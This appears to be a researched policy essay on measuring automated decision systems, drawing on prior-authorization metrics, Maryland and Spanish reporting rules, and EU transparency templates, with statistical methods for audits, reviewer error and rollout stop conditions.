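Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* reports that the plan denied 2,461 non-urgent requests and that 147 of 152 appeals (97%) succeeded. Its *2025 MEDICARE-H2246 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* reports that a smaller plan denied 117 and that seven of eight appeals (88%) succeeded. The lower percentage doesn't show that the second plan was firmer or more accurate. If one more of its eight appeals had failed, its rate would have been 75%, and in both plans successful appeals amount to 6% of denials.

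Counts can also reveal errors. The West Virginia Bureau for Medical Services' *CMS Prior Authorization Metrics Report* lists 694 denials of standard requests and 1,388 denials made on time. The second number is exactly twice the first, so one is wrong or the two lines use different definitions. The same report shows that 27.5% of requests were approved only after the reviewer extended the deadline, a delay that an approval rate of 98.5% doesn't show.

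CMS has moved towards requiring counts. It "highly recommends" them in its template, and KFF reports that in a July 2026 update CMS said it expects them, though it still doesn't require them. The proposed federal rule would require them, extend reporting to drugs, and add the number of denials upheld on appeal. It wouldn't require a breakdown by type of service, and its new metrics don't cover the use of AI or which contractor made the decision. A separate pilot collects figures by service from Medicare Advantage insurers that volunteer them. The administration has indicated that it will make detailed reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year, but KFF expects the data to take several years to appear.

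Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025), insurers must already report each quarter whether they used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in making adverse decisions. They must also name the five postal areas with the most adverse decisions relative to claims. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* also covers the type of service and the number of reversals, and a public dashboard lets anyone compare companies and services.

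The AI question provides limited information, partly because, as with the bill before Congress, much depends on what counts as using AI. The question also covers only refusals. If insurers report AI in 80% of them, that might mean the software is harsh, or that insurers use it for 80% of all decisions. *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, Kwei's presentation for the state regulator, lists other gaps that participants raised, such as partial denials and refusals on administrative grounds. It also includes the question of what data could show how many patients stop treatment early because they fear losing coverage.

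European rules have gone further on accuracy. Since July 2025 online platforms have had to use common templates for their reports, and the European Commission's list of required contents includes removals, account terminations, moderation teams and the accuracy of automated systems. The largest platforms report twice a year. The list doesn't include violations that a platform missed, so a platform can report everything on it without showing the violations its users still see.

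Spain has the most demanding rules for customer service. Cuatrecasas' *Impact of the new Customer Service Act* (2025) says companies must comply before 28 December 2026. The law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) covers large companies and basic services such as energy, water and transport. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point. Companies can't send a satisfaction survey before resolving the case, or close a case because their own deadline has passed. They must publish a yearly evaluation, and an accredited outside auditor must check that each measurement is within 5% of its true value.

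That audit would catch an ambulance service that "corrected" its response times. It wouldn't show whether customers got their refunds, because most of the parameters concern speed and access. The speed rule is also loose, because companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes only "on average". Half of those callers could wait five minutes if the other half got through at once. If a complaint is incomplete and the customer doesn't supply what's missing within the time allowed, which is at least ten working days, the law treats the case as resolved. Banks and insurers are exempt from the survey, evaluation and audit rules.

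### Whether publication improves service

Publishing figures has changed at least one set of rules. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers submit detailed prior authorization data, with counts for each type of service. KFF reports that the state then banned prior authorization for many kinds of in-network care, including some, such as physical therapy, that had been among the most frequently requested and were nearly always approved. Patients and doctors there should face less delay, though nobody has yet shown that their health or costs improved.

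The data worked in Massachusetts because a regulator had enough detail to find pointless reviews and the power to end them. The federal figures rely more on patients comparing insurers, which is hard to do because most insurers used their own formats. KFF's researchers couldn't find any marketplace figures for one large insurer. The English star ratings, which put managers' jobs at risk, shortened waits but also encouraged cheating. Publishing figures seems most likely to help when someone can act on them and someone else checks them.

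### Cost, privacy and other objections

Audits cost less than they might seem to. At ten minutes a case and $50 an hour, reviewing 1,825 customer conversations takes about 304 hours and costs $15,200. Having a doctor review the same number of cases, at half an hour each and $150 an hour, would cost about $137,000, which a WISeR firm could earn by denying roughly 34 nerve stimulators. A small business can't afford either audit, but it can read 100 cases. If five are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%, which is imprecise but would be enough to detect a disaster like Michigan's.

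Privacy is a more serious objection to measuring repeat contact, because linking someone's calls, chats and emails creates a detailed record of their problems. The deployer can limit that record by replacing names with codes, keeping only each contact's date and topic, and deleting the link after the seven days. Auditors need fuller files, but only for the sample. Spain's law gives them access to the data they need, subject to data protection rules.

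Before the test, nobody knows whether the automated service is better, so assigning people to it at random is no less fair than launching it in one region first, provided that everyone can still ask for a person. Some people object that random assignment gives one group a worse service. This objection is stronger where a mistake could leave someone without income or medical care. An insurer shouldn't refuse treatment at random, but it can send a random sample of the software's proposed refusals to independent doctors before they take effect, and count how many the doctors reject.

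Expert reviewers disagree, and when errors are rare this can badly inflate an error rate. Let e be the true rate, s the share of real errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly call errors:

Observed rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

With e at 5%, s at 80% and f at 5%, reviewers report 8.75%, and more than half of the errors they report aren't errors. Sending disputed cases to a third reviewer reduces f. A deployer can also estimate s and f from cases with a known answer and solve for e:

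e = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 5%

Reviewer disagreement distorts comparisons less than it distorts individual error rates. If the same reviewers judge both groups without knowing which is which, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). An AI with a true error rate of 8% would appear to have a rate of 11%, but its gap from the old service would appear as 2.25 points instead of three. The observed difference still has the correct sign as long as reviewers do better than guessing.

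People will game these measures too if their bonuses depend on them, but some defences are easy. The deployer can draw the audit sample only after cases close, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked, and have the reviewers report to someone outside the project. It can also pair measures so that gaming one worsens another. If a company hides its phone number, repeat contact falls, but fewer people who need help will reach a person, and more of the customers who don't contact the company again will say, when asked, that their problem is unsolved.

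### A baseline and conditions for stopping

The cases suggest a procedure for launching an automated service, though no one has tested it as a whole.

Before launch, the deployer would measure the old service over a typical period, long enough to collect the samples above, using the same definitions and reviewers that it will use afterwards. A baseline from an unusually difficult period, such as the Social Security Administration's worst month or a shop's Christmas rush, would make the new service look better by comparison. The baseline should also include staff errors.

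The deployer would then write down how much it will let an outcome worsen and when it will check. Suppose the limit is a rise of two percentage points in repeat contact. With 9,700 contacts in each group, the 95% range extends about 1.4 points on either side of the measured change.

| Measured rise | 95% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 | Expand, because the whole range is below the limit |
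| 1.0 points | −0.4 to 2.4 | Stay at the current size and collect more data |
| 1.8 points | 0.4 to 3.2 | Pause, because the service is worse and may be past the limit |

This rule requires evidence that expanding the system is justified. Alibaba's trial found no significant rise in repeat contact on the chats its AI could take, but the range included increases of up to 5.2 points, so under this rule the company would have collected more data before giving the system to everyone. Deployers have to set the dates of the checks in advance, because a manager who looks every day will eventually see a good result by chance.

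A single severe error, such as a wrongful fraud accusation or a patient sent home too early, should stop automated decisions of that kind until someone finds the cause, whatever the averages are. If the cause is a rule or a software fault, the deployer should reopen every case it affected, including those nobody appealed.

Reversing a launch also requires people who can take the work back. The Commonwealth Bank could withdraw its job cuts within weeks because its staff were still answering the phones. A company that keeps a tenth of its contacts as a holdout group still has trained staff running the old service, and they could teach others. Rebuilding the rest would still take months, so the company should delay larger cuts until it has the results.
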